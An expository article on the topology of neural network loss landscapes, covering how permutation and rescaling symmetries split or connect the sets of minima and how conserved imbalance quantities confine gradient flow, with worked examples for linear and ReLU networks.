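# Disconnected minima in neural networks: can symmetries put the global optimum out of reach of some initialisations?

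## What are the minima of a neural network, and which symmetries do its weights have?

A neural network is a function whose output depends on its input and on many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training usually starts from random weights and changes them in many small steps to make the outputs agree with a set of examples. In most networks, many different weight settings compute exactly the same function, and the transformations that turn one such setting into another are the network's symmetries. Symmetries increase the number of best weight settings, which may then form several disconnected sets. They also restrict how the weights can change during training. Because of these two effects, training might start from weights that can never lead to any of the best settings.

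### The two-layer ReLU network

Much of the exact theory concerns one small architecture. The network takes an input $x$, which is a list of $d$ numbers, and passes it to $n$ hidden neurons. Neuron $k$ has $d$ incoming weights, written together as $w_k$, and one outgoing weight $a_k$. The neuron multiplies each input number by the matching incoming weight and adds up the products, which gives $w_k \cdot x$. If that sum is negative, the neuron replaces it by zero. The network then multiplies each neuron's result by its outgoing weight and adds everything up:

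$$f(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{n} a_k \max(0,\, w_k \cdot x).$$

The function $\max(0, z)$ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. The network has two layers of weights but only one layer of hidden neurons, so some authors call it "shallow" or "one-hidden-layer". Nurisso, Leroy and Vaccarino (2024), in *Topological obstruction to the training of shallow ReLU neural networks*, write the same network with matrices and allow several outputs, in which case $a_k$ becomes a list of numbers too. Practical networks usually add a constant, the bias, inside each neuron. An extra input that always equals 1 has the same effect, so the formula doesn't need a separate bias term.

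A weight setting, written $\theta$, is one complete choice of all the weights. It consists of $n(d+1)$ numbers, so it is a point in the parameter space, which has $n(d+1)$ dimensions. Even with two inputs and two hidden neurons, this space has six dimensions.

### Loss, gradient flow and minima

Suppose there are $N$ training examples, each an input $x_i$ with a desired output $y_i$. The training loss is the average error over them,

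$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big),$$

where $\ell$ measures the error on one example, for instance the squared difference. The weights enter this loss only through the network's outputs. In practice people often add a penalty on large weights (weight decay), and the loss then depends on the weights directly as well.

Gradient descent lowers the loss step by step. The gradient $\nabla L(\theta)$ lists how steeply the loss rises as each weight increases, and every step moves the weights the opposite way:

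$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - h\,\nabla L(\theta_t).$$

The step size $h$ is the learning rate. Stochastic gradient descent, the version in everyday use, estimates the gradient from one example or a small batch at a time. Theorists mostly study gradient flow, the limit in which the steps become infinitely small and the weights trace out a continuous curve:

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\nabla L(\theta).$$

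*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the flow as an idealisation of gradient descent with small steps, and not as a different principle. What it buys is simpler mathematics. Wherever the loss is smooth, it changes along the flow at the rate $-\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2$, so it can never go up. (ReLU has a kink at zero, where it has no single slope. Nurisso and colleagues handle the kink with a generalised gradient that allows a range of slopes.)

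A global minimum is a weight setting with the lowest training loss the architecture can attain, which need not be zero. A local minimum is a setting with no nearby setting that has lower loss. A local minimum is spurious if its loss is higher than that of a global minimum.

Even the smallest network can have both global and spurious minima. Take one neuron with one input, $f(x) = a\max(0, wx)$, and one training example with input 1 and desired output 1. With squared error, the loss is $(a\max(0,w) - 1)^2$. It is zero exactly when $w$ is positive and $aw = 1$, so the global minima form one branch of a hyperbola. When $w$ is negative, the neuron outputs zero on the example whatever $a$ is, so the loss is 1 and stays 1 under any small change of the weights. The point $w = -1$, $a = 1$ is therefore a spurious minimum, though a flat one.

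The same example shows that gradient descent and gradient flow can reach different minima. At $w = 1$, $a = 2$, the loss is also 1, and its slope is 4 in the direction of $w$ and 2 in the direction of $a$. A gradient descent step from there with $h = 0.1$ leads to $w = 0.6$, $a = 1.8$ and cuts the loss to 0.0064. A step with $h = 0.5$ leads to the spurious minimum at $w = -1$, $a = 1$, where gradient descent stays because the gradient is zero. Gradient flow from the same start reaches the curve of global minima without $w$ becoming negative. Results about gradient flow apply to gradient descent only under conditions on the step size.

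### Exchanging and rescaling neurons

Now take two inputs and two hidden neurons, with these weights:

$$w_1 = (1, 2),\quad a_1 = 3,\quad w_2 = (2, -1),\quad a_2 = -1.$$

For the input $(1, 1)$, the first neuron computes $1 + 2 = 3$ and contributes $3 \times 3 = 9$. The second computes $2 - 1 = 1$ and contributes $-1$, so the output is 8. For the input $(1, -1)$, the first neuron's sum is negative, so it contributes nothing. The second contributes $-3$, so the output is $-3$.

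| Weight setting | $w_1$ | $a_1$ | $w_2$ | $a_2$ | Output at (1, 1) | Output at (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 2) | 3 | (2, −1) | −1 | 8 | −3 |
| Neurons exchanged | (2, −1) | −1 | (1, 2) | 3 | 8 | −3 |
| First neuron rescaled by 2 | (2, 4) | 1.5 | (2, −1) | −1 | 8 | −3 |
| First neuron multiplied by −1 | (−1, −2) | −3 | (2, −1) | −1 | −1 | −6 |

The second row shows the permutation symmetry. Swapping two hidden neurons in the same layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, only changes the order of the terms in the next layer's sums. Reed and Marks (1999) explain in their textbook *Neural Smithing* that each neuron then computes what the other used to, so the rest of the network is unaffected. This holds for any activation function, not just ReLU, as long as all neurons in the layer use the same one.

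Rescaling, in the third row, does depend on ReLU. For any positive number $\alpha$, $\max(0, \alpha z) = \alpha\max(0, z)$. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by $\alpha$ therefore multiplies its result by $\alpha$, and dividing the outgoing weight by $\alpha$ cancels the change. Negative factors don't work, as the last row shows, because they turn the neuron on where it was off and off where it was on. So rescaling never changes the sign of an outgoing weight. Because the argument involves only the weights attached to one neuron, it also holds for every hidden neuron of a deeper ReLU network.

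Other architectures have different symmetries, which Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) survey in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*. For example, a network that uses the smooth function tanh in place of ReLU has no rescaling symmetry, but flipping the signs of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights together leaves the network's output unchanged. In transformers, the architecture behind current language models, whole attention heads can change places.

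### Orbits and copies

The orbit of a weight setting is the set of all settings that the symmetries can turn it into. For the two-neuron network above, the orbit contains every setting with

$$w_1 = \alpha(1, 2),\quad a_1 = \tfrac{3}{\alpha},\quad w_2 = \beta(2, -1),\quad a_2 = -\tfrac{1}{\beta}$$

for positive $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and every such setting with its two neurons exchanged. Every point of the orbit computes the same function and has the same loss. If one point is a global minimum, all of them are.

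Permutation produces separate copies of a minimum. If no neuron is zero or a rescaled version of another, there are $n! = 1 \times 2 \times \dots \times n$ copies, one for each order of the $n$ neurons, which is 2 for two neurons and 3,628,800 for ten. Rescaling stretches each copy into a continuous family with one free direction per neuron. In the two-neuron example each copy becomes a two-dimensional surface in the six-dimensional parameter space, and in the one-neuron example the orbit of a global minimum is the whole hyperbola branch. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) states that, at a typical minimum where the loss is smooth enough, the matrix of second derivatives has at least as many zero eigenvalues, which correspond to directions with no curvature, as there are neurons to rescale. Weight decay removes these flat directions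 because it favours the point in each rescaling family with the smallest weights, but it leaves the permuted copies unchanged.

*A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) proves that, for almost every weight setting of a two-layer ReLU network, the settings that compute the same function are exactly those reachable from it by permutation and rescaling.

- If a neuron's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights can take any values without effect.
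- If two neurons have incoming weights that point in the same direction, one of them can take over part or all of the other's contribution.
- The identity $\max(0, z) - \max(0, -z) = z$ produces a less obvious family. Take three neurons with incoming weights $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$ and outgoing weights all equal to 1. The incoming weights add up to zero, and as a result reversing the sign of all three leaves the function unchanged. For the input $(1, 1)$ both versions give 2.

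"Almost every" refers to parameter space as a whole, and global minima are not typical points of it. When a network has more neurons than its task requires, some of its global minima are exceptions because a spare neuron has outgoing weight zero. The set of global minima can also be larger than any orbit because the loss depends on the function only at the $N$ training inputs, where two different functions may agree.

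### What it means for a set to be in one piece

A set is connected if it cannot be split into two separated parts. The letter "o" is connected, but the dot on the letter "i" is separate from its stem, so "i" is disconnected. A horseshoe is connected even though the straight line between its two ends runs outside it. A plane with one point removed is still connected because a path can go around the missing point, but removing an entire straight line leaves two separate parts.

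A set is path-connected if every two of its points can be joined by a continuous path inside the set. Every path-connected set is connected. The converse fails only for rather contrived sets, and Nurisso and colleagues prove that the two properties are equivalent for the sets on which they show that gradient flow moves. Path-connectedness is the natural notion for training because gradient flow follows a continuous path.

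The connected components of a set are its largest connected pieces. Topologists call the number of components the zeroth Betti number, $\beta_0$. For example, the letter "i" has $\beta_0 = 2$ because its dot and stem are separate.

The orbit of the two-neuron example also has two connected components ($\beta_0 = 2$). On one, $w_1$ is a positive multiple of $(1, 2)$, and on the other it is a positive multiple of $(2, -1)$. Rescaling keeps a weight setting within its component, while exchanging the neurons moves it to the other. The full set of global minima may still be connected, because minima outside the orbit might connect the two components.

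### Connected minima and reachable minima

Even if the global minima form a single connected set, training from a given starting point may be unable to reach any of them.

Global minima can be connected and still be out of reach of some initialisations. The one-neuron network is an example. Its global minima form a single curve, but gradient flow from $w = -1$, $a = 1$ never moves, so the loss stays at 1.

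Disconnected minima need not prevent training from reaching a global minimum. The function $(z^2 - 1)^2$ of a single number $z$ has two isolated minima, at $1$ and $-1$. Gradient flow reaches $1$ from every positive starting point and $-1$ from every negative one, and fails only if it starts at exactly zero. The permuted copies of a network's best weights are all equally good, so a training run needs to find only one.

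In larger networks, too, training can fail to find a global minimum even when the minima are connected. In *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021) trained networks to imitate a fixed network with four hidden neurons. They proved that adding a fifth neuron joins all the permuted minima into one connected set, provided the activation function is smooth (which excludes ReLU) and the training data cover the whole input space. But when they trained networks of width five from 50 random starts, only a fraction of the runs found a global minimum, while networks of width 45 found one consistently. The minima are connected at both widths, so connectedness cannot explain the difference.

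The word "component" can add to the confusion, because it applies to more than one set. Rescaling symmetry makes gradient flow conserve certain quantities, which confines a run to part of parameter space, and that part may be in several pieces. Nurisso, Leroy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Topology and Geometry of the Learning Space of ReLU Networks* that a network that starts in one of these pieces cannot reach an optimum in another. These are components of the region open to the run, which can be disconnected even when the set of global minima is connected.

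## How do symmetries split the set of minima, and does a split stop training?

### The smallest example

Without its ReLU, a network with one input, one hidden neuron and one output only multiplies the input by two numbers, the weight $w_1$ into the neuron and the weight $w_2$ out of it. (The index now counts layers, not neurons.) For one training example with input 1 and desired output 1, half the squared error is

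$$L(w_1, w_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - w_1 w_2)^2.$$

The loss is zero wherever $w_1 w_2 = 1$. These points form a hyperbola with two branches, one where both weights are positive and one where both are negative. No path inside the set connects the two branches, because $w_1$ would have to pass through zero, where the product is 0.

The split comes from a symmetry. Multiplying $w_1$ by any nonzero number $g$ and dividing $w_2$ by $g$ leaves the product unchanged. Here $g$ can be negative, whereas in a ReLU network it has to be positive. A positive $g$ slides a minimum along its branch, and a negative $g$, such as $-1$, moves it to the other branch. The minima form two separate pieces because the nonzero numbers do, one positive and one negative.

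To see where training ends up, write out the gradient flow:

$$\frac{dw_1}{dt} = (1 - w_1w_2)\,w_2, \qquad \frac{dw_2}{dt} = (1 - w_1w_2)\,w_1.$$

Adding and subtracting the two equations simplifies them. With $u = w_1 + w_2$ and $v = w_1 - w_2$,

$$\frac{du}{dt} = (1 - w_1w_2)\,u, \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = -(1 - w_1w_2)\,v,$$

and the solution is

$$u(t) = u(0)\,e^{S(t)}, \qquad v(t) = v(0)\,e^{-S(t)}, \qquad S(t) = \int_0^t (1 - w_1w_2)\,ds.$$

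An exponential is always positive, so $u$ never changes sign. Since $u$ is positive on one branch and negative on the other, its initial sign determines which branch the flow can reach.

It remains to check that the flow gets there. The gap between the product and its target obeys

$$\frac{d}{dt}(1 - w_1w_2) = -(w_1^2 + w_2^2)(1 - w_1w_2),$$

so it shrinks to zero as long as $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ stays away from zero. If the product starts below 1, then $|u|$ grows, and $w_1^2 + w_2^2 = (u^2 + v^2)/2$ is always at least $u(0)^2/2$. If the product starts above 1, then $w_1^2 + w_2^2 \ge 2w_1w_2 > 2$. Either way, every start with $u \neq 0$ ends at a global minimum.

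Training fails only from starts with $w_1 = -w_2$ exactly. From these starts, $u$ remains zero, both weights shrink to zero, and the loss levels off at 0.5. The point $(0, 0)$ is a saddle, where the loss falls in the direction $(1, 1)$ and rises in the direction $(1, -1)$. The flow approaches it along $(1, -1)$.

At the starting point $(2, -1)$, the product is $-2$ and the loss is 4.5. The exponentials cancel in $uv = w_1^2 - w_2^2$, so it keeps its initial value of 3. At first $w_1$ falls and $w_2$ rises. When $w_2$ crosses zero, $w_1$ is $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$ and the loss is 0.5, the same as at the saddle, but the gradient here isn't zero, so the flow continues. It ends where $w_1w_2 = 1$ and $w_1^2 - w_2^2 = 3$, near $(1.82, 0.55)$.

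| Start | $u$ at the start | End | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −1) | 1 | (1.82, 0.55) | 0 |
| (1, −2) | −1 | (−0.55, −1.82) | 0 |
| (1.01, −1) | 0.01 | (1.005, 0.995) | 0 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0.5 |

A start close to the line $w_1 = -w_2$ still succeeds, but it takes longer because the flow moves slowly near the saddle. Near zero, $u$ grows roughly like $e^t$, so a start ten times closer to the line takes about $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ more units of time.

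The starting point also determines where on the branch gradient flow ends. According to *Beyond the Edge of Stability via Two-step Gradient Updates* (2022), the curvature of the loss across the hyperbola is $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, so minima with unequal weights are sharper. The curvature is about 3.6 at $(1.82, 0.55)$ and 2 at $(1, 1)$. Gradient flow that starts with unequal weights ends with unequal weights, whereas gradient descent with steps large enough to overshoot can move towards the balanced minimum.

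### Almost every start

In this example the minima are disconnected, but training still reaches one of them from almost every starting point. The exceptions have zero volume, like a line in a plane, so a starting point drawn at random from a continuous distribution has probability zero of being an exception.

A similar result holds for wider linear networks, which compute $W_l \cdots W_2 W_1 x$ with one weight matrix per layer. Bah, Rauhut and colleagues (2019), in *Learning deep linear neural networks*, proved that with two layers of any width and squared error, gradient flow reaches a global minimum from almost every start, provided the training inputs span the whole input space. Their proof has three parts:

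- The flow always converges to some critical point, meaning a point where the gradient is zero.
- With two layers, every critical point that is not a global minimum is a strict saddle, where the loss curves downwards in at least one direction.
- Gradient flow converges to strict saddles only from a set of starts with zero volume.

*Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (2016) had already proved the third point for gradient descent with a small constant step size. *Convergence of gradient descent for learning linear neural networks* (2021) extended the linear-network result to gradient descent, for step sizes below a bound that depends on the region of initialisations.

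The guarantee is weaker with three or more layers. All second derivatives vanish when every weight is zero, so the saddle there is no longer strict. Bah and colleagues proved that almost every start for these networks reaches the lowest loss possible for a product matrix of some rank $k$, where rank is the number of independent directions in the matrix's output. Their theorem doesn't rule out a $k$ below the highest rank the network allows, in which case the final loss could be above the global minimum.

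### Counting components with determinants

How many pieces can the minima of a linear network have? Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry*, gave an exact count for networks whose $l$ weight matrices are all square, of size $h \times h$. They assume that the training inputs and desired outputs form two invertible $h \times h$ matrices, $X$ and $Y$. The loss can then reach zero, and it does so exactly when

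$$W_l \cdots W_2 W_1 = Y X^{-1}.$$

The right-hand side is invertible, so every matrix on the left must be invertible. The first $l - 1$ layers can be any invertible matrices, and the equation then determines the last one. The set of minima therefore has the same shape as the set of all choices of $l - 1$ invertible matrices.

The invertible matrices of a given size form two components, one with positive determinant and one with negative. The determinant is zero exactly when a matrix is not invertible, and it changes continuously along a path, so any path from a positive to a negative determinant passes through a matrix that isn't invertible. Two invertible matrices whose determinants have the same sign can always be joined by a path of invertible matrices. Each of the $l - 1$ free choices therefore doubles the number of components, giving $2^{l-1}$ at any width. Two layers give 2 components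 and ten layers give 512. For $h = 1$ and $l = 2$, the components are the two branches of the hyperbola.

These determinants separate minima from one another but need not separate a starting point from the minima, because training moves through weight settings with positive loss, where a weight matrix may stop being invertible. For instance, $w_2$ passes through zero on the way from $(2, -1)$ to $(1.82, 0.55)$. A determinant does block training from some special starting points. The product stays negative along the line $w_1 = -w_2$, and a lemma in *Lecture Notes on Linear Neural Networks* (2024) gives the corresponding result for the determinant of a product of matrices.

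### Permutations and skip connections

With at least two neurons per hidden layer, exchanging neurons moves a minimum from one component to another. One of the examples that Zhao and colleagues give has two layers of width two and these two minima:

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix},\; W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{and} \qquad W_1' = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix},\; W_2' = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

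Both pairs have the same product. The determinant of the first layer is 1 in one and $-1$ in the other, so the minima lie in different components. Exchanging the two hidden neurons of the first network swaps the rows of $W_1$ and the columns of $W_2$:

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Now the first layer has determinant $-1$ as well, and a path to the second minimum exists. One such path uses

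$$W_1(\varphi) = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\varphi & \sin\varphi \\ \sin\varphi & -\cos\varphi \end{pmatrix}$$

for $\varphi$ from 90° to 180°. Its determinant is always $-1$, and a matching second layer keeps the loss at zero throughout.

The same method works at any depth. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer flips the signs of the determinants of the weight matrices just before and just after that layer. We can move one minimum into the component of another by going through the hidden layers from first to last and swapping two neurons wherever the determinant of the incoming matrix differs in sign from the other minimum's. The determinants of the last matrices then also agree in sign, because both minima have the same product of weight matrices. The set of minima still has $2^{l-1}$ components, but they are copies of one another. When $h = 1$, this kind of matching is impossible because there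 is no second neuron to swap with.

The number of components also depends on the architecture. A skip connection adds the input of a group of layers to their output, as in the residual networks (ResNets) common in image recognition. Zhao and colleagues compared three-layer networks with 1×1 weights, with and without a skip connection around the first two layers. If the input and the desired output are both 1, the conditions for zero loss are

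$$w_3 w_2 w_1 = 1 \quad \text{without the skip}, \qquad w_3(w_2 w_1 + 1) = 1 \quad \text{with it}.$$

We can count the components by solving for $w_3$. Without the skip, $w_3 = 1/(w_1w_2)$, so each point of the $(w_1, w_2)$ plane that is not on an axis gives one minimum. Removing the axes leaves four quadrants, and therefore four components. With the skip, $w_3 = 1/(w_1w_2 + 1)$, so we remove only the hyperbola $w_1w_2 = -1$. This leaves three components, one between the hyperbola's two branches and one beyond each branch.

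Zhao and colleagues suggest that such a reduction might help explain why residual networks work well. In this example, however, the four components didn't stop training even before the skip was added. At any critical point of the network without the skip that isn't a global minimum, at least two of the three weights are zero. Gradient flow in a linear network conserves the differences between the squared norms of the layers, here $w_1^2 - w_2^2$ and $w_2^2 - w_3^2$, so it can approach such a point only if two weights start with the same magnitude. Those initialisations have zero volume, and gradient flow reaches a global minimum from all others.

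### One extra hidden neuron

A two-layer linear network with $h$ inputs, $h$ hidden neurons and $h$ outputs has two components of minima when its data are full-rank. With one more hidden neuron it has a single component. In the smallest case, one hidden neuron becomes two, and the condition for zero loss becomes

$$a_1 b_1 + a_2 b_2 = 1,$$

where $b_1, b_2$ are the incoming and $a_1, a_2$ the outgoing weights. Setting

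$$(b_1, b_2) = (a_1, a_2) = (\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$$

satisfies it for every angle. At $\theta = 0$ the first neuron has both weights equal to 1 and the second is unused. At 90° the second neuron does all the work, which leaves the first free to change sign. At 180° both weights of the first neuron equal $-1$. This path connects what were two separate branches.

For general $h$, the first layer $W_1$ is an $(h+1) \times h$ matrix, and the second layer $W_2$ must satisfy $W_2W_1 = M$, where $M = YX^{-1}$. Because $M$ is invertible, $W_1$ must be injective, meaning that it never sends two different inputs to the same hidden values.

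First, the injective $(h+1) \times h$ matrices form a connected set. Appending a suitable column to such a matrix makes it square and invertible, and flipping the column's sign if necessary makes the determinant positive. A path of invertible matrices connects any two square matrices with positive determinant. Dropping the last column along this path gives a path of injective matrices between the original two.

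Second, for each injective $W_1$, the second layers with $W_2W_1 = M$ are the solutions of a system of linear equations. They form an affine space, such as a line or a plane, in which a straight segment joins any two points. One solution is

$$W_2 = M(W_1^\top W_1)^{-1}W_1^\top,$$

and it varies continuously with $W_1$. To get from one minimum to another, slide the second layer to this solution, move the first layer along its path while the second follows the formula, and then slide the second layer to its final value. The loss is zero all the way. A straight line between the two minima would not do in general, as the loss along it can be arbitrarily high.

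The extra neuron also changes the shape of the set of failing starts. In the two-neuron example, gradient flow fails only if each neuron's incoming weight is exactly the negative of its outgoing weight. This condition describes a plane in the four-dimensional weight space, which a path can go around, whereas with one neuron it described a line that cut the plane of weights in two. The failing starts have zero volume in both cases, so joining the branches hardly changes the chance that a random start succeeds.

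Trager, Kohn and Bruna (2019), in *Pure and Spurious Critical Points*, had already proved a theorem that covers both cases. It applies to linear networks with layers of any width. If $r$ is the smallest width, counting the input and output, and the best product matrix has rank $r$, then the weight settings that produce that matrix form exactly $2^b$ components, where $b$ is the number of hidden layers of width $r$.

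| Layer widths, input to output | Smallest width $r$ | Hidden layers of width $r$ | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–1–1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3–3–3–3 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 3–3–4–3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 3–4–4–3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5–2–5 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

If the rank of the best product is below $r$, the set of minima is always connected. For example, if the desired output in the smallest network is 0 instead of 1, the minima satisfy $w_1w_2 = 0$ and form the two coordinate axes, which meet at the origin.

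Trager and colleagues also found that splitting a linear network's weights into several layers, with all the symmetries this creates, adds no spurious minima if the loss is smooth and convex (bowl-shaped) as a function of the product matrix. Such a loss can have spurious minima in weight space only if it already has them on the set of matrices that the network can produce. Ordinary squared error has no spurious minima.

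Other convex losses can have local minima that aren't global if a narrow hidden layer limits the rank. In an experiment on 3×3 matrices of rank at most one, the researchers tried 2,000 randomly distorted versions of squared distance. Only 597 had a single local minimum, and the other 1,403 had two to four. These extra minima arise because the network can't produce every matrix, so a network that can doesn't have them.

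### Nonlinear networks

The components can also be counted exactly for a few nonlinear networks. *Geometry and Optimization of Shallow Polynomial Networks* (2025) treats networks that square each neuron's weighted sum, so the output is $\sum_k \alpha_k (w_k \cdot x)^2$, which equals $x^\top S x$ for a symmetric matrix $S$. If $S$ has rank $r$ and $s_+$ positive eigenvalues, and the network has exactly $r$ neurons, the weights that compute this function form $4\binom{r}{s_+}$ components when $S$ has eigenvalues of both signs and 2 when it doesn't. For example, $x_1^2 - x_2^2$ has eight components with two neurons. All eight are copies of one another, related by swapping the neurons and reversing the signs of incoming weight vectors.

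In most nonlinear networks, the known symmetries don't determine how many connected components the set of minima has. If all minima lie on one orbit, they have at most as many components as the symmetry group. If they lie on several orbits, the number also depends on how the orbits fit together. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a plane without its origin, with a symmetry that multiplies both coordinates by the same nonzero number. Each orbit is a line with a gap at the origin and so has two pieces, yet the whole set is connected. They also construct a disconnected set in which every orbit is connected. Extending their count to nonlinear networks would require the complete set of symmetries, which is unknown for many architectures, and an account of how the orbits fit together.

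Deeper ReLU networks can have "hidden" symmetries that neither permutation nor rescaling accounts for, according to the survey of parameter symmetries by Zhao and colleagues. The survey cites experiments in which hidden symmetries were more likely in deeper networks and less likely in wider ones. Even where the symmetries are known, a spare neuron can connect the permuted copies of a minimum, much as it does in linear networks. *Effects of width-dependent model hyperparameters and ℓ2-regularization on the loss landscape* (2026) proves this for two-layer ReLU networks with weight decay and one-dimensional data.

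The linear results also don't guarantee that training succeeds in nonlinear networks. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) does prove that gradient flow reaches a global minimum from almost every start, but the theorem applies only when the loss is averaged over the whole distribution of inputs and training changes only the two incoming weight vectors. When the outgoing weights are trained as well, their signs matter. From $(1, -2)$, the linear network reached zero loss by making its incoming weight negative and moving to the negative branch. With a ReLU, the same training example has global minima only on the positive branch.

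## Why can gradient flow fail to leave one region of parameter space?

### Two equivalent starts with different ends

Suppose a single ReLU neuron $f(x) = a\max(0, wx)$ is trained on one example with input 1 and desired output 1, using half the squared error as the loss. We compare gradient flow from two starting points, $(w, a) = (2, -1)$ and $(w, a) = (1, -2)$. Halving $w$ and doubling $a$ turns the first into the second, so both compute the same function and have a loss of 4.5.

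While $w$ is positive, the ReLU has no effect on this example, so the flow follows the same path as in the linear network. From $(2, -1)$, $w$ stays positive and the run ends at the same global minimum, near $(1.82, 0.55)$. From $(1, -2)$, $w$ reaches zero when $a = -\sqrt{3} \approx -1.73$. The linear network continued past this point, but the ReLU neuron switches off, its gradient vanishes, and the loss stays at 0.5.

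The two networks compute the same function but train so differently because their initial gradients differ. Both output $-2$, which is 3 too low. At $(2, -1)$, the flow changes $w$ at a rate of $-3$ and $a$ at a rate of $6$, so it mostly corrects the output weight. At $(1, -2)$, the rates are $-6$ and $3$, so it mostly shrinks the incoming weight.

The second run would have failed even if the neuron had stayed on. The output weight $a$ is positive at the minima, but gradient flow keeps $w^2 - a^2$ at its initial value of $-3$, so $a^2$ can never fall below 3 and $a$ cannot change from negative to positive.

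### From the symmetry to a conserved quantity

The rescaling symmetry implies the same law for every hidden neuron of the two-layer ReLU network. Rescaling one neuron $k$ by a factor $\alpha > 0$, with the others fixed, moves its weights along the curve $(\alpha w_k,\, a_k/\alpha)$. This curve lies in the orbit of the original weights, so the loss is constant along it unless training uses weight decay.

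To find the direction of the curve at the original weights, differentiate with respect to $\alpha$ and set $\alpha = 1$. The first part gives $w_k$ and the second gives $-a_k$. The direction is therefore $(w_k, -a_k)$, with zeros for the weights of all other neurons. Since the loss doesn't change in this direction, its gradient must be orthogonal to it:

$$w_k \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_k} - a_k \frac{\partial L}{\partial a_k} = 0.$$

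Under gradient flow, each weight changes at minus the rate given by its own part of the gradient. Hence

$$\frac{d}{dt}\big(\lVert w_k\rVert^2 - a_k^2\big) = 2\,w_k\cdot\frac{dw_k}{dt} - 2\,a_k\frac{da_k}{dt} = -2\Big(w_k\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_k} - a_k\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_k}\Big) = 0.$$

The quantity

$$c_k = \lVert w_k\rVert^2 - a_k^2$$

is the neuron's imbalance, and it keeps its initial value for the whole run. Nothing in the derivation depends on the training data or on how the loss measures errors.

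We can check the orthogonality on the two-neuron network with $w_1 = (1, 2)$, $a_1 = 3$, $w_2 = (2, -1)$ and $a_2 = -1$. For the input $(1, 1)$ it outputs 8. Suppose the desired output is 7, so the error is 1. With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient for the first neuron is $(3, 3)$ in its incoming weights and $3$ in its output weight. Multiplying the weights by their gradients gives $1 \times 3 + 2 \times 3 = 9$ for the incoming weights and $3 \times 3 = 9$ for the output weight, which cancel when we subtract one from the other. For the second neuron, both products are $-1$, so they cancel too.

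The numbers 9 and $-1$ are also the neurons' contributions to the output, because each product equals the error times the neuron's contribution, whichever layer of weights we compute it from. Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, based their proof on this kind of calculation. The calculation uses only the fact that ReLU returns its input times its slope. At the kink, where the input is zero, this holds for any slope between 0 and 1, so the imbalance stays constant even when a run passes through points where the loss has no ordinary gradient.

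Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli had already derived the law for linear networks in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013), and observed that the two weights of a decoupled input–output pathway move along a hyperbola. Du and colleagues extended the law to every hidden neuron of deep networks with ReLU and similar activations. They thought it helped training, because a network that starts with small weights also starts with small imbalances. These stay small, so no layer can grow much larger than the next, which partly explains why gradient descent converges.

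### Which symmetries give such a law?

Saxe and colleagues justified the law with Noether's theorem, a result in physics that derives a conserved quantity from each continuous symmetry of a system. For example, if the laws of motion are the same at all times, energy is conserved. Nguyen and Montúfar (2026) show in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* that the connection is looser for gradient flow. A continuous symmetry assigns a direction to each point of parameter space, and if these directions are the gradient of some function, gradient flow conserves that function. Rescaling meets this condition because $(w_k, -a_k)$ is the gradient of $\tfrac12(\lVert w_k\rVert^2 - a_k^2)$.

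Not every symmetry gives a conserved quantity. In Nguyen and Montúfar's example, a two-layer linear network with $2\times2$ weight matrices has four independent continuous symmetries but only three independent conserved quantities, and rotating the hidden layer doesn't add a fourth. Permutation doesn't give a conserved quantity in this way either, because it jumps from one weight setting to another and so has no direction for the gradient to be orthogonal to.

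Any further conserved quantities in a ReLU network would restrict training even more. *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow* (2023) reduces the question of whether they exist to a finite-dimensional one for two-layer ReLU networks, provided that no two neurons switch on and off along the same hyperplane. If the network has one output, then while a neuron is on, the output depends on that neuron's weights only through the $d$ products in $a_k w_k$. If $a_k$ is not zero, the gradients from all possible data sets span $d$ of the neuron's $d+1$ directions, leaving only $(w_k, -a_k)$. So each neuron has one conservation law that holds for every data set, and there is no other such law independent of these.

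### The shape of the invariant set

The invariant set of a starting point consists of all weight settings with the same imbalances $c_1, \dots, c_n$ as that point. Gradient flow never leaves this set. With one output, parameter space has $n(d+1)$ dimensions, and the invariant set generally has $nd$ because fixing each of the $n$ imbalances removes one dimension.

With two inputs, a neuron has only three weights, so we can picture its part of the invariant set. If its incoming weights are $u$ and $v$, they satisfy

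$$u^2 + v^2 - a^2 = c.$$

Draw $u$ and $v$ as horizontal directions and $a$ as height.

- For positive $c$, the equation describes a hyperboloid of one sheet, shaped like a cooling tower. At height $a = 0$ it has a waist, a circle of radius $\sqrt{c}$. A path can go from the upper half to the lower half through the waist.
- For negative $c$, it describes a hyperboloid of two sheets. These are two separate bowls, one opening upwards from $a = \sqrt{-c}$ and one opening downwards from $a = -\sqrt{-c}$.
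- For $c = 0$, it describes two cones that touch at their tips, where all three weights are zero.

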